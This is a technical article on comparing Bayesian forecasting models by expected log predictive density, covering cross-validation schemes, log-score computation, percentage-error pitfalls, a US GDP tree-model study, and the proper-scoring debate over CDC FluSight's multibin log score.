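# Comparing Bayesian forecasting models by expected log predictive density on held-out data

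## What expected log predictive density is and how it is estimated

Expected log pointwise predictive density (ELPD) measures how well a Bayesian model predicts data not used to fit it. Statisticians use it mainly to compare models of the same series, where the model with the higher ELPD appears from the data to be the better forecaster. ELPD applies to forecasts that are probability distributions, such as those for next quarter's economic growth or next week's hospital admissions. It takes account of the uncertainty in a forecast as well as its centre.

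### Scoring a forecast distribution

A Bayesian model has parameters, written θ, such as the slope of a trend or the size of the random scatter around it. The modeller starts with a prior distribution for θ and updates it with the data y to get the posterior distribution, p(θ | y). For most models nobody can write the posterior as a formula, so software samples from it, typically a few thousand times. Each sample, called a posterior draw, contains a value for every parameter and implies its own forecast.

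The predictive distribution is the average of those forecasts. For a new value ỹ it is

p(ỹ | y) = ∫ p(ỹ | θ) p(θ | y) dθ

where p(ỹ | θ) is the density of ỹ when the parameters are fixed at θ. The average carries both the scatter that would remain if θ were known and the doubt about θ itself. A common shortcut is to insert a single best estimate of θ, which keeps the scatter and drops the doubt. Vehtari and Ojanen (2012), in *A survey of Bayesian predictive methods for model assessment, selection and comparison*, call the result a plug-in predictive distribution.

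A score combines a forecast and its outcome into one number. Many forecasters first reduce the distribution to a single value and then compute the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), the average of |actual − forecast| / |actual|, expressed as a percentage. MAPE does not account for the width of the forecast distribution. The log score, which the statistician I. J. Good proposed in 1952, is computed from the distribution itself, as the logarithm of the predictive density at the value that occurred. Logarithms here are natural, and a higher log score is better.

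Take two forecasts of annual growth, both normal distributions centred on 2%, one with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points and the other with a standard deviation of 2. If growth turns out to be 2.5%, the narrow forecast scores −0.73 and the wide one −1.64. If growth turns out to be 4%, the narrow forecast scores −8.23 and the wide one −2.11. The percentage error is the same for both forecasts in each case, because their centres are the same. The formula for a normal forecast with mean μ and standard deviation σ makes the trade-off explicit:

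log score = −½ log(2πσ²) − (y − μ)² / (2σ²)

Widening the forecast lowers the term −½ log(2πσ²), but it also shrinks the penalty for a miss.

A forecaster therefore cannot gain, on average, by overstating or understating the uncertainty. Suppose outcomes scatter around μ with a standard deviation of 1. A forecaster who reports σ = 1 can expect a score of −1.42. Reporting σ = 0.5 lowers the expected score to −2.23, and reporting σ = 2 lowers it to −1.74. The log score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get the best expected score when they report the distribution they believe. It is also local because it depends only on the density at the value that occurred. Vehtari and Ojanen note that it is the only score that is both proper and local, apart from rescaled versions of itself.

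### From one outcome to an expectation

A single log score depends on luck. What a modeller would like to know is the score to expect on new data, and ELPD is the name for that quantity. Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2016), in *Practical Bayesian model evaluation using leave-one-out cross-validation and WAIC*, define it for n new data points, taken one at a time, as

ELPD = Σᵢ ∫ pₜ(ỹᵢ) log p(ỹᵢ | y) dỹᵢ, with i running from 1 to n.

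Here pₜ is the true distribution of the new data. For each point, the integral averages the log score over the values the point might have, weighted by their probability under pₜ. The sum adds these averages across the points.

Maximising this quantity minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth pₜ to the forecast q. This divergence is the expected value, under pₜ, of log pₜ − log q, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree. ArviZ's *Model Comparison*, a guide from the makers of a Python library for Bayesian analysis, explains that the divergence splits into a part that involves the forecast and a part that depends only on the truth, so ranking models by expected log score is the same as ranking them by divergence. In the example above, the forecasts with σ = 0.5 and σ = 2 score 0.81 and 0.32 below the forecast that matches the truth, and these differences equal their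 Kullback–Leibler divergences from the truth.

The obvious difficulty is that nobody knows pₜ. The standard remedy is to replace the integral with values that have actually occurred:

ELPD ≈ Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | training data)

The model is fitted to the training data and scored on the held-out data yᵢ, which are kept out of the fit. Every form of cross-validation shares this step. *Approximate leave-future-out cross-validation for Bayesian time series models* (Bürkner, Gabry and Vehtari, 2019) describes the resulting error as "hard to quantify but also unavoidable".

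Holding data out matters because a model scores too well on the data it was fitted to, even when the model family contains the true process (Gelman, Hwang and Vehtari, 2013, *Understanding predictive information criteria for Bayesian models*). Vehtari (2018), in *Collinear demo with mesquite bushes*, predicts the logarithm of leaf weight for 46 bushes, once with six predictors such as canopy volume and total height, and once with none. When each bush is scored by a model fitted without it, the totals are −19.4 with predictors and −62.6 without. When the models are scored on the same bushes they were fitted to, the totals rise to about −11.8 and −60.7. The increase is 7.6 for the model with predictors and only 1.9 for the model without, so in-sample scoring favours the more flexible model.

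### Ways of holding data out

The simplest method is to split the data once, fit the model to one part, and score it on the rest. This requires only one fit, but the choice of split is arbitrary, and a different split can give a different score.

An expanding window suits forecasts better. The modeller fits the model to the first stretch of a series and scores its prediction of the next value, then adds that value to the training data, refits, and scores the prediction of the one after. The cross-validation section of the user's guide to Stan, a widely used language for Bayesian modelling, suggests this for household energy use, with each week's data used to test a model fitted only to the earlier weeks.

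Leave-future-out cross-validation (LFO) is the general name for schemes in which every held-out observation, or block of observations, is scored by a model fitted only to earlier data. The expanding window is its usual form. Bürkner and colleagues also set a minimum history L, since a model with almost no data behind it cannot forecast sensibly. With L = 10, scoring starts at the eleventh observation. For a series of N values forecast one step ahead, the estimate is

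ELPD(LFO) = Σᵢ log p(yᵢ₊₁ | y₁, …, yᵢ), with i running from L to N − 1.

Leave-one-out cross-validation (LOO) scores each observation with a model fitted to all the others, so every fit uses nearly all the data. In a time series, however, the others include later observations, so the model interpolates where a forecaster would have to extrapolate. LOO therefore overestimates forecasting performance.

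K-fold cross-validation divides the data into K groups, often ten, and scores each group with a model fitted to the remaining groups. Leave-one-group-out cross-validation does the same with groups already present in the data, such as countries or patients, so it tests how well a model predicts data from a new country or patient.

The best cross-validation scheme for estimating how well one model will forecast may not be the best for choosing between two. Vehtari (2020), in *Cross-validation FAQ*, argues that LFO is not the only legitimate scheme for choosing between forecasting models. Many of LFO's fits use short histories, which makes its scores noisy. K-fold cross-validation scores are optimistic, but the optimism may largely cancel when one model's score is subtracted from another's. Citing 2025 work by Alex Cooper and colleagues, Vehtari expects K-fold cross-validation with a joint log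 score, explained below, to pick the better time-series model more reliably than LFO.

### Calculating the score from posterior draws

The density p(yᵢ | training data) is an integral over the posterior, and software approximates it with posterior draws. Given S draws θ₁, …, θ_S from the model fitted to the training data,

log p(yᵢ | training data) ≈ log [ (1/S) Σₛ p(yᵢ | θₛ) ]

To estimate the log predictive density of one held-out value, we compute the density that the model gives to the observed value under each posterior draw of the parameters, average these densities over the draws, and take the logarithm of the average. In most time-series models, the density for each draw also depends on the preceding values of the series, but the order of the steps is the same.

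A common mistake is to take the logarithm of each draw's density before averaging, which can change the result considerably. If two draws give the observed value densities of 0.2 and 0.02, the average density is 0.11, and its logarithm is −2.21. Taking logarithms first gives −1.61 and −3.91, which average to −2.76. This is the logarithm of the geometric mean of the densities, 0.063, instead of the arithmetic mean, 0.11.

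By Jensen's inequality, the average of the logs never exceeds the log of the average, and equals it only when every draw gives the same density. The mistake therefore lowers the score most where the draws disagree most, and it can reverse the ranking of a model with a tight posterior and one with a loose posterior. Vehtari and Ojanen discuss the average of the logs as a criterion in its own right, called Gibbs utility. They object that it describes the typical quality of the individual draws and does not correspond to any single forecast that anyone could issue. The log of the average is the score of the predictive distribution, which is the model's forecast.

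Densities can be too small for a computer to store. In double precision, anything below about e⁻⁷⁴⁵ becomes zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Stan's *Evaluating posterior predictive densities* gives the usual fix, known as log-sum-exp, which keeps every density as a logarithm, subtracts the largest one before exponentiating, and adds it back at the end. With two draws whose log densities are −1000 and −1002, the score, which is still the log of the average density, is −1000 + log(1 + e⁻²) − log 2, or −1000.57.

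### Pointwise and joint scores

"Pointwise" in ELPD means that the density of each held-out value is averaged over the draws separately, the logarithm of each average is taken, and the logarithms are added. A joint score instead multiplies the densities of all the held-out values within each draw, averages these products over the draws, and takes a single logarithm.

The pointwise and joint scores generally differ. If the earlier example had two held-out values, and one draw gave both a density of 0.2 while the other gave both 0.02, the pointwise score would be 2 × log 0.11, or −4.41. The joint score would be the logarithm of the average of 0.04 and 0.0004, or −3.90. It is higher because the same draw gives both values the higher density. If each draw gave the higher density to a different value, the pointwise score would still be −4.41, but the joint score would fall to −5.52.

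A joint score is the score a forecaster would get by predicting the values in turn and updating the posterior after each one, whereas a pointwise score uses the same posterior for every value. Vehtari and Ojanen say pointwise scores are more common because in many applications the outcomes do not arrive in time for an update, the number of future values is often unknown, and the joint density can be harder to compute. Gelman and colleagues add that pointwise scores fit naturally with cross-validation.

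Both joint and pointwise scores are in use, sometimes under similar names. The example code in Stan's guide adds up the log densities of the whole test set within each draw, so its output is a joint score. Bürkner and colleagues combine the two approaches for forecasts several steps ahead. They score each block of future values jointly, then add the block scores.

### Sums, means and nats

Vehtari and colleagues define ELPD as a sum, so its size grows with the number of held-out points. Vehtari and Ojanen divide by that number and report a mean. Gelman and colleagues use "elpd" for a single new data point and "elppd" for the sum. A reader has to check which version a paper reports, because a total difference of 0.5 between two models is slight, but a mean difference of 0.5 over 500 points is a total difference of 250.

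Log predictive density is measured in nats, and a difference of one nat corresponds to a factor of e, about 2.72, in density. For the mesquite bushes, the model with predictors scores 43.2 nats higher in total, or 0.94 nats per bush, so it gave the observed value of a typical bush about 2.6 times the density that the model without predictors did.

The score of a single model is harder to interpret. When outcomes are categorical, a natural baseline is the score from giving every category equal probability. Vehtari describes a researcher whose model of data with 22 categories scored around −461 per observation. Equal probabilities would have scored log(1/22), or about −3.1, so the code had to be wrong. After a correction, the scores were near −2.3. Continuous outcomes have no such baseline. A density can exceed one, which makes the log score positive, and its size depends on the unit of measurement.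 Recording growth as 0.02 instead of 2% multiplies every density by 100, which adds about 4.61 nats per observation to every model's score.

### Models for y and models for log y

The same dependence on units sets a trap when one model predicts a quantity y and another predicts its logarithm, a common situation with series that grow exponentially. Density is probability per unit, and a unit of log y is not a unit of y. A narrow interval of width d on the log scale covers a width of about y × d on the original scale. The probability inside it is the same either way, so the density of y equals the density of log y divided by y. In logarithms,

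log density of y = log density of log y − log y

The subtracted term is the Jacobian correction. It has to be made at every held-out point before anyone compares the two models.

The correction is often larger than any plausible difference between the models. The score of −19.4 for the mesquite bushes is for forecasts of the logarithm of leaf weight in grams. These logarithms average about 5.93, so the correction for 46 bushes is about −273, and the same forecasts score about −292 as forecasts of weight. A rival model of weight itself that scored −280 would be better, although −280 looks far worse than −19.4. *Regression and Other Stories*, by Gelman, Hill and Vehtari, makes this correction for the same bushes by subtracting the log of each bush's weight from its score before comparing a model of weight with a model of log weight.

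When both models predict log y, no correction is needed because it would be the same for both and would cancel. A Jacobian correction cannot make a model of whole-number counts comparable with a continuous one, so the modeller first has to convert the continuous forecast into probabilities for whole numbers, for instance by computing how much of its probability falls in the interval around each one.

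### Three approximations behind a reported figure

A published ELPD estimate can involve up to three approximations. It uses observed data in place of future data, averages over posterior draws instead of computing an integral exactly, and may reweight those draws instead of refitting the model.

Using observed data in place of future data is usually the largest source of error. A few dozen held-out values are a small sample, and they may be unrepresentative if the future differs in kind from the past. The modeller can rarely obtain more of them. Replacing the integral with draws introduces Monte Carlo error, which shrinks as the software takes more draws. For the mesquite model with predictors, which used 4,000 draws, Vehtari reports a Monte Carlo error of 0.1 nats in the total of −19.4. The standard error from having only 46 bushes is 5.3 nats.

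Exact cross-validation can mean fitting a model hundreds of times. Importance sampling avoids most of that work by reweighting the draws from one fit to approximate those from another. Vehtari and colleagues supply a diagnostic, Pareto k-hat, that detects when the importance weights are too uneven to trust. In the mesquite example, the diagnostic was satisfactory for all 46 bushes when the target was log weight, so one fit was enough. When the target was weight in grams, the diagnostic gave warnings, so Gelman and colleagues set aside the reweighted score and refitted the model ten times.

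## US GDP forecasts: what percentage error leaves out

Percentage error compares the centre of a forecast with the outcome. Suppose two models each forecast an index of economic output with a normal distribution centred on 110, one with a standard deviation of 10 and the other with a standard deviation of 2. If the index turns out to be 100, both have a percentage error of 10%, but the wide forecast has a log score of −3.72 and the narrow one −14.11, because the wide forecast gave the outcome about 33,000 times as much density. If the index turns out to be 109, both have a percentage error of 0.9%, but the narrow forecast has the higher log score, −1.74 compared with −3.23, because it gave the outcome 4.4 times as much density.

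### Splitting the log score of a normal forecast

The normal log score given earlier is the logarithm of the density

p(y) = 1 / (σ√(2π)) × exp(−(y − μ)² / (2σ²))

The logarithm turns this product into a sum of three terms:

log p(y) = −½ log(2π) − log σ − ½ ((y − μ)/σ)²

The constant, −½ log(2π), is about −0.92 for every normal forecast. The spread term, −log σ, depends only on the width of the forecast, so the forecaster knows it before the outcome. The error term, −½((y − μ)/σ)², depends on how many standard deviations the forecast missed by.

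| Outcome | σ | Constant | Spread term | Error term | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | −0.92 | −2.30 | −0.50 | −3.72 |
| 100 | 2 | −0.92 | −0.69 | −12.50 | −14.11 |
| 109 | 10 | −0.92 | −2.30 | −0.01 | −3.23 |
| 109 | 2 | −0.92 | −0.69 | −0.13 | −1.74 |

Cutting σ from 10 to 2 raises the spread term by log 5, or 1.61 nats, regardless of the outcome, but it also multiplies the error term by 25. The two effects cancel when the index is 3.66 points from 110, so the narrow forecast scores higher only for outcomes between about 106.3 and 113.7.

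Over many held-out points with the same σ, the average log score is

−0.92 − log σ − MSE / (2σ²)

where MSE is the mean squared error of the forecast centres. Its square root, RMSE, is a typical miss in the units of the data. For a given set of misses, the σ that maximises this average is the RMSE itself, and the average then becomes −1.42 − log(RMSE). If two models issue normal forecasts of constant, well-chosen width, the log score and RMSE therefore rank them the same way, and a 10% cut in RMSE is worth about 0.11 nats per observation. The rankings can differ when a model misstates its width, when the right width changes over time, or when the outcomes do not scatter normally.

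Varying the width of the forecast distribution over time matters a good deal in macroeconomics, because calm decades alternate with turbulent ones. If half of all quarters have a standard deviation of 0.5 and the other half a standard deviation of 2, a model that uses the correct value for each quarter scores −1.42 on average. A model with the same centres and the best constant standard deviation, 1.46, scores −1.80. Their point errors are identical, but over 56 quarters their total scores differ by 21 nats. Clark (2009), in *Real-Time Density Forecasts from VARs with Stochastic Volatility*, found that letting volatility vary over time materially improved forecast distributions for US GDP growth, unemployment, inflation and the federal funds rate.

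### Forecasting US growth with trees

*Minnesota BART* (Lima, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) scored a set of models on both point error and log score, and the two measures gave different results for GDP. The data are 22 quarterly US series from 1965 to 2019, including real GDP, employment, consumer prices, housing starts and interest rates. The models use GDP as a growth rate and the federal funds rate without transformation.

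Forecasters of such data commonly use a vector autoregression (VAR), which predicts each series as a weighted sum of the recent values of all the series. Lima and colleagues replaced the weighted sum with Bayesian additive regression trees (BART). A regression tree sorts quarters into groups using a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether unemployment was below 6% in the previous quarter, and assigns a number to each group. BART adds up many small trees, so the fitted relationship can curve or jump, which a linear VAR does not allow. *Beyond Point Forecasts* (2026), a survey of probabilistic forecasting, includes *Minnesota BART* among current tree-based methods.

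The difficulty is the number of predictors. With 13 past values of each of 22 series, every equation has 286 candidates, while the first training set has only 160 quarters. The prior on which candidates the trees use therefore matters, and the study compares three:

- Ordinary BART gives every candidate the same chance of appearing in a question.
- The sparse prior pushes the chances of most candidates close to zero.
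- The Minnesota prior adapts an idea from linear VARs of the 1980s. Lopes (2025), in *Large Bayesian Additive Vector Autoregressive Tree Models*, reduces it to two rules: a series' own past matters more than the past of other series, and the recent past matters more than the distant past.

In the Minnesota prior, a series' own value from l quarters ago has weight 1/l², so last quarter's value has 16 times the weight of the value from a year ago. Values of other series have half the weight, adjusted for differences in variance.

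Each prior had a version with constant volatility and one with volatility that changes over time. The benchmark was a small linear Bayesian VAR with changing volatility. Lima and colleagues first trained the models on data up to the end of 2004, then forecast one to four quarters ahead with an expanding window that ran to the end of 2019. They used 5,000 posterior draws for each forecast. The forecast is normal given any single draw, but the average over draws is a mixture of normals, so the split into spread and error terms is only a guide to its score.

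For GDP, the sparse prior tended to beat the Minnesota prior on point error, but the Minnesota prior had the best log score, ahead of ordinary BART and the linear benchmark. Its constant-volatility version scored highest, with the changing-volatility version close behind, so changing volatility cannot explain the Minnesota prior's lead.

For the federal funds rate, Lima and colleagues write that the sparse prior had larger point errors than the benchmark but had the best log score at all four horizons, with the Minnesota prior second. For inflation, ordinary BART with changing volatility had the best log scores beyond one quarter ahead.

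*Minnesota BART* (2025) has no tables of results, so the sizes have to be read from the scales of its graphs. The scales have the following labelled limits, with RMSE divided by the benchmark's RMSE and log scores summed over 56 quarters.

| | GDP growth | Federal funds rate |
|---|---|---|
| Relative RMSE, all horizons | 0.7 to 1.2 | 0.6 to 0.9 |
| Lowest log score, 1 quarter ahead | −60 | −10 |
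| Lowest log score, 2 quarters ahead | −80 | −40 |
| Lowest log score, 3 quarters ahead | −100 | −60 |
| Lowest log score, 4 quarters ahead | −120 | −80 |

These limits show the rough range across models, not any single model's score. A total of −60 is about −1.1 nats per quarter, and −120 is about −2.1. For the funds rate one quarter ahead, the scale also extends up to 15.

The table also casts doubt on the funds-rate result. A relative RMSE below 1 means that a model beat the benchmark, so a graph whose scale stops at 0.9 cannot show the sparse prior losing to it. Either the text or the graph is wrong. GDP is the sounder example because its scale includes values above and below 1.

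The splitting formula shows how a model with worse point forecasts can get a better log score. Suppose one model has an RMSE of 1 and a predictive standard deviation of 0.5, and another has 1.2 for both. The first model is overconfident and averages −2.23 per quarter, while the second averages −1.60, a lead of 35 nats over 56 quarters. If the first model's standard deviation were 1, matching its RMSE, it would average −1.42 and score higher than the second. It is unclear whether something like this happened with GDP, because Lima and colleagues do not break the scores down.

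The GDP result is only suggestive. The 56 quarters include one deep recession, and a few quarters in 2008 and 2009 could account for much of a gap in log score. Forecasts four quarters ahead also overlap, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would, and the study reports no tests of the score differences. The tree models used more data series than the benchmark, so a lead over it could come partly from the extra data. *Minnesota BART* (Lopes, 2026), a later talk on the same model, uses the same evaluation period, 2005 to 2019, which excludes the collapse and rebound of 2020.

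### The point forecast that minimises MAPE

Lima and colleagues measured point error with RMSE. Businesses more often use percentage error. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, collects three surveys from 1995 to 2007 in which between 44% and 52% of respondents used absolute percentage error and 10% or fewer used squared error.

A model that produces a whole distribution has to reduce it to one number before anyone can compute such an error, and the best number depends on the error measure. Squared error is lowest on average for the mean of the distribution, and absolute error for the median. For MAPE the answer is less familiar. The absolute percentage error of a forecast x is

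|x − y| / y = (1/y) × |x − y|

which is an absolute error with weight 1/y. Its expected value under a forecast density f(y) is the integral of |x − y| × f(y)/y. Apart from a constant, this is the expected absolute error under a new density proportional to f(y)/y. The best forecast is therefore the median of that reweighted density, as Gneiting shows. Dividing by y shifts weight towards small outcomes, so this median is lower than the ordinary one.

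The best forecast for MAPE can be calculated exactly if the outcome is lognormal, meaning that its logarithm is normal. If the logarithm has mean m and standard deviation s, reweighting by 1/y moves its mean to m − s² and leaves s unchanged, so the best forecast is the ordinary median times exp(−s²). With a median of 100 and s = 0.5, that is 100 × exp(−0.25), or about 78. The outcome will exceed 78 about 69% of the time, but forecasting 78 still gives an expected percentage error of 38%, compared with 43% for the median and 50% for the mean of 113.

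Percentage error has no upper limit when a forecast is too high, but it can't exceed 100% when a positive forecast is too low. For example, a forecast of 100 has an error of 50% if the outcome is 200 and 100% if the outcome is 50.

In a more extreme example, Gneiting simulates 100,000 days of a volatile asset value and compares three forecasters. The statistician knows the process and predicts the true mean for each day, the optimist always predicts 5, and the pessimist always predicts 0.05. The statistician has the lowest squared error, at 5.07, against 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. But the pessimist has the lowest mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), with an average miss of 14,000 times the actual value against 258,000 times for the statistician. Outcomes near zero are so common in this process that lowering any positive forecast improves its MAPE, so no best forecast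 exists. A forecast of practically zero brings the error down to 100%.

The size of the bias depends on the forecast's uncertainty, s. The factor exp(−s²) lowers the forecast by 22% when s is 0.5, by 1% when s is 0.1, and by 0.04% when s is 0.02. An s of 0.02 is plausible for the level of GDP a year ahead, but for sales of a new product or the size of an epidemic, the bias can be large. A modeller who has to minimise MAPE can fit the model in the usual way, draw values from its predictive distribution, weight each by 1/y, and report the weighted median. Comparing models by the MAPE of their ordinary medians is riskier, because a model that forecasts too low can beat one with the right distribution.

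### Outcomes near zero

Percentage error also makes the same miss look much larger when GDP growth is close to zero. If growth is 3% and the forecast was 3.5%, the error is 17%. If growth is 0.1% and the forecast was 0.6%, the error is 500%, though both forecasts missed by half a point. If growth is exactly zero, the error is infinite, or undefined if the forecast was zero too. The federal funds rate stayed below 0.25% from 2009 until late 2015, so a miss of a tenth of a point in those years could be an error of 100%. An average percentage error for 2005 to 2019 would depend mostly on those years, when the rate hardly moved.

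Forecasting the level of GDP instead of its growth avoids small denominators, but it changes the percentage error even though the forecast is the same. If a forecaster expects growth of 3% and the economy grows by 2%, the error is 50% for growth and about 1% for the level. The differences between models' log scores stay the same, because converting growth into a level is only a change of unit once last year's GDP is known.

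Hyndman and Koehler (2005), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, found that many recommended error measures break down in common situations. Division by zero fills the tables of *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* with infinite values. They proposed the mean absolute scaled error (MASE) as the standard replacement:

MASE = mean of |actual − forecast| ÷ mean of |yₜ − yₜ₋₁| over the training data

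Mean absolute scaled error (MASE) divides a model's average absolute error by the average absolute error, in the training data, of a naive forecast that each value will equal the one before. If growth typically changed by 0.5 points from quarter to quarter in the training data and a model misses by 0.4 points on average, its MASE is 0.8. The denominator does not depend on the outcome being forecast, so a quarter with zero growth does not cause division by zero. For a single series, the best forecast under MASE is the ordinary median, which removes the incentive to forecast low. A series that barely moved during training still has a tiny denominator, so its MASE can be large enough to dominate an average over many series. Like MAPE and RMSE, MASE does not depend on the stated uncertainty, so the two forecasts centred on 110 would also receive equal scores.

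### When one number is enough

Point errors are easier to interpret than log scores. A finance minister can make sense of forecasts that miss growth by 0.8 percentage points on average, whereas a log score of −1.3 means little without another model to compare it with. *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment* (2022), a guide for machine-learning and actuarial work, says people report RMSE instead of mean squared error because RMSE has the same units as the quantity being forecast. It attributes the popularity of percentage errors partly to their lack of units, which lets an analyst put large and small countries on one scale.

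Some uses also call for a single figure. Leger, Rizzi and Basellini (2025), in *Modelling and short-term forecasting of seasonal mortality*, forecast monthly deaths in 25 European countries to estimate excess mortality, the number of deaths above the number expected without a shock such as COVID-19. The estimate is reported deaths minus expected deaths, so an error in the expected number changes it by the same amount. Leger and colleagues chose between models by RMSE and MAPE, which suits that purpose. National death counts are far from zero and fairly predictable, so MAPE's bias toward low forecasts should do little harm. However, the models also produce prediction intervals, and neither measure tests whether those intervals are the right width. The width matters when judging whether a small excess is more than ordinary variation.

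Choosing a single number can require the whole forecast distribution. Suppose a shop loses three times as much from each item it runs short of as from each item left over. Its best order is the 75th percentile of demand. If the two forecasts centred on 110 described demand, the best order would be about 117 under the wide forecast and 111 under the narrow one. Gneiting advises settling the target before forecasting starts, either by telling forecasters which error measure will apply or by asking for a particular feature of their distribution, such as the mean or a given percentile.

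Reporting both kinds of measure takes little extra work once a model has produced a distribution. *Forecasting in small open emerging economies* (Taveeapiradeecharoen and Aunsri, 2025) compares Bayesian models of Thai inflation by point error, log score and CRPS, which accounts for how far a forecast's probability lies from the outcome. The best models in the paper improved both the point forecasts and the distributions, so the two kinds of measure need not conflict.

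### A higher log score with a worse point forecast

The log score can also mislead when used as a proxy for a different goal. In *Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?*, Deshpande, Ghosh and colleagues (2022) construct examples in which the model with the higher held-out log score has the larger point error, or in which the approximation with the higher score is further from the target posterior. Their scores are means per observation.

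The simplest example is a straight line. The outcome equals x plus noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a normal distribution. One model has the right line but assumes normal noise. The other assumes Laplace noise but has a fixed intercept of 0.45 where the true intercept is zero. After fitting both to 100,000 observations, Deshpande and colleagues tested them on 395,000 more:

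| | Log score | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Right line, wrong noise | −1.420 | 1.000 |
| Wrong line, right noise | −1.389 | 1.025 |

The standard error of each log score is only 0.002, so chance does not explain the reversal. The true distribution would score −1.347, so assuming normal noise lowers the score by 0.073 nats per observation, while using the wrong line lowers it by 0.042. The log score reflects every difference between the forecast distribution and the true one, and here the shape of the noise matters more than a small error in the centre. The first model is better if only the centre is needed, and the second is better for estimating the probability of a large miss.

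Another example uses data from a wavy curve with a little noise. A model with a periodic pattern recovers the curve well, with an RMSE of 0.355, but the researchers fixed its noise variance at 1.6, which is far too high. A second model misses the wave and predicts a nearly flat line, with an RMSE of 0.737. The flat model gets the higher log score because its predicted uncertainty matches its larger errors. The normal formula gives roughly −1.19 for the periodic model and −1.11 for the flat one. If the periodic model's standard deviation matched its RMSE, it would score about −0.38. Checking both point error and log score before discarding a model can therefore show when it makes more sense to fix the noise estimate.

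Deshpande and colleagues also object to picking the approximation with the highest held-out log score, a common practice when the exact posterior is too hard to compute. In one experiment, the noise in 100 observations grows with x, but the model assumes that it is constant. The exact posterior gives a 95% interval for the slope of 0.63 to 1.07, so the outcome clearly rises with x. The team then gradually widened an accurate approximation, and the log score kept rising because the extra uncertainty about the slope made up for noise that the model understated. The version with the highest score gives an interval of −0.29 to 1.99, which includes zero, so a researcher who relied on it would no longer conclude that x has any effect.

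The same thing happened without deliberate widening. Deshpande and colleagues fitted a straight line to 500 observations from a curve, using SWAG, which approximates the posterior from the path of an optimiser. The exact interval for the slope was −1.96 to −1.79. Of the five optimiser settings they compared, the one with the highest log score approximated the posterior worst, giving an interval of −4.46 to 0.74.

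Even when the model had the right form, some approximations that were too wide scored higher than the exact posterior in an experiment with ten observations. The exact posterior has the best expected score averaged over true parameter values drawn from the prior, but this experiment had a single true value, and the wider approximations happened to put more probability near it. The effect should fade with a correct model and plenty of data, because the exact posterior's forecast approaches the true distribution.

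All these cases arise because a held-out log score measures how close the whole predictive distribution is to the process that generates the data. It doesn't measure how close an approximate posterior is to the exact one, and it doesn't separate the accuracy of the centre from that of the rest of the predictive distribution. Deshpande and colleagues call their paper "neither a blanket indictment nor recommendation" of the log score, and they accept that it can be a compelling measure when the goal is prediction. To judge a posterior approximation, they suggest other checks, such as comparing it with a long run of a trusted sampling method or testing it on models whose exact posterior has a formula.

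## Influenza and COVID-19 forecasts: the log score against its rivals

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs FluSight, a challenge in which teams of researchers forecast each influenza season week by week. For years the organisers ranked the teams by a version of the log score. The organisers of a similar effort for COVID-19 chose another score, which FluSight later adopted. The arguments over these choices concern two features of the log score. It depends only on the probability a forecast gave to what happened, and it falls without limit as that probability approaches zero.

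### Probabilities in bins

FluSight teams forecast the percentage of outpatient visits due to flu-like symptoms one, two, three and four weeks ahead. They also forecast the season's peak percentage, its peak week and the week it would begin. For each target, they submitted a probability for every bin of possible values. Bins were 0.1 percentage points wide for the percentages and one week wide for the dates. With bins, the log score is the logarithm of a probability instead of a density, so it is never above zero. A team that gave 30% to the correct week would score log 0.3, or −1.20.

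CDC softened this rule by giving credit for probability in neighbouring bins and by putting a floor of −10 under the score. CDC's *Forecast Evaluation*, the rules for one early season, gives the example of a team that assigned probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1 to weeks 44, 45 and 46. If the season began in week 45, CDC would add the three probabilities, and the team would score log 0.6, or −0.51. Later rules counted five bins (half a percentage point) on either side for percentages and one week on either side for dates. The floor applied to teams that gave the outcome no probability, whose score would otherwise be minus infinity, and to teams that missed a week.

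### How a forecaster could gain by misreporting

Write S(F, y) for the score of forecast F when outcome y occurs, with higher scores better. For S to be proper, honest reporting must get the best expected score, so for every pair of distributions F and G,

E[S(G, Y)] ≥ E[S(F, Y)] when Y has distribution G.

The rule is strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when F and G are the same, as with the ordinary log score. *An extended note on the multibin logarithmic score* (Bracher, 2019) shows that the multibin log score, which gives credit for neighbouring bins, is not proper.

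In Bracher's simplest example, a forecaster believes the season will peak in week 3, 4 or 5, with probability 1/3 for each.

| Report | Score if week 3 | Score if week 4 | Score if week 5 | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 for each week | −0.41 | 0 | −0.41 | −0.27 |
| Week 4 for certain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The false report never scores worse than the honest one, and it scores better in two cases out of three. Under the ordinary log score, the honest report would get −1.10 in every case, while the false one would get minus infinity in two out of three.

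The general proof uses a blurred forecast, which spreads the probability in each bin of the original evenly over that bin and its d neighbours on either side. The multibin score of the original forecast equals the ordinary log score of the blurred forecast plus the constant log(2d + 1). Because the log score is proper, forecasters do best when the blurred forecast matches their belief. They therefore have an incentive to submit a forecast sharper than their belief, chosen so that blurring it brings it as close to that belief as possible.

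Bracher applied this strategy to forecasts that Los Alamos National Laboratory had submitted for the 2016–17 season. The altered forecasts scored better on all seven targets. For the percentage one week ahead, the average score rose from −0.30 to −0.19. But the altered forecasts were spikes separated by gaps, and would have been little use to a health official. Bracher doubted that any team had cheated deliberately, but teams often tune their models to the official score by cross-validation, which could produce the same distortion unintentionally.

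Nicholas Reich and colleagues replied on the organisers' side with a letter about how useful different scores are in public health. In an earlier paper, they had acknowledged that the multibin score is improper but defended it as a measure of "accuracy of practical significance". Few decisions depend on whether 2.3% or 2.4% of visits are for flu. The tolerance also made scores less sensitive to later corrections of the data. The two sides agreed that the score was improper but disagreed about how much that mattered. Bracher advised ranking teams by a proper score and reporting easier measures beside it. FluSight stopped using the multibin score after the 2018–19 season.

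Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020) point out in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* that the floor of −10 is also improper. Suppose a forecaster believes that a bin has a small probability p, but reports zero and moves p to likelier bins. The expected score changes by about p × (−9 − log p), which is a gain whenever p is below e⁻⁹, or about 1 in 8,100. The gain is tiny, so this flaw matters much less in practice than the credit for neighbouring bins.

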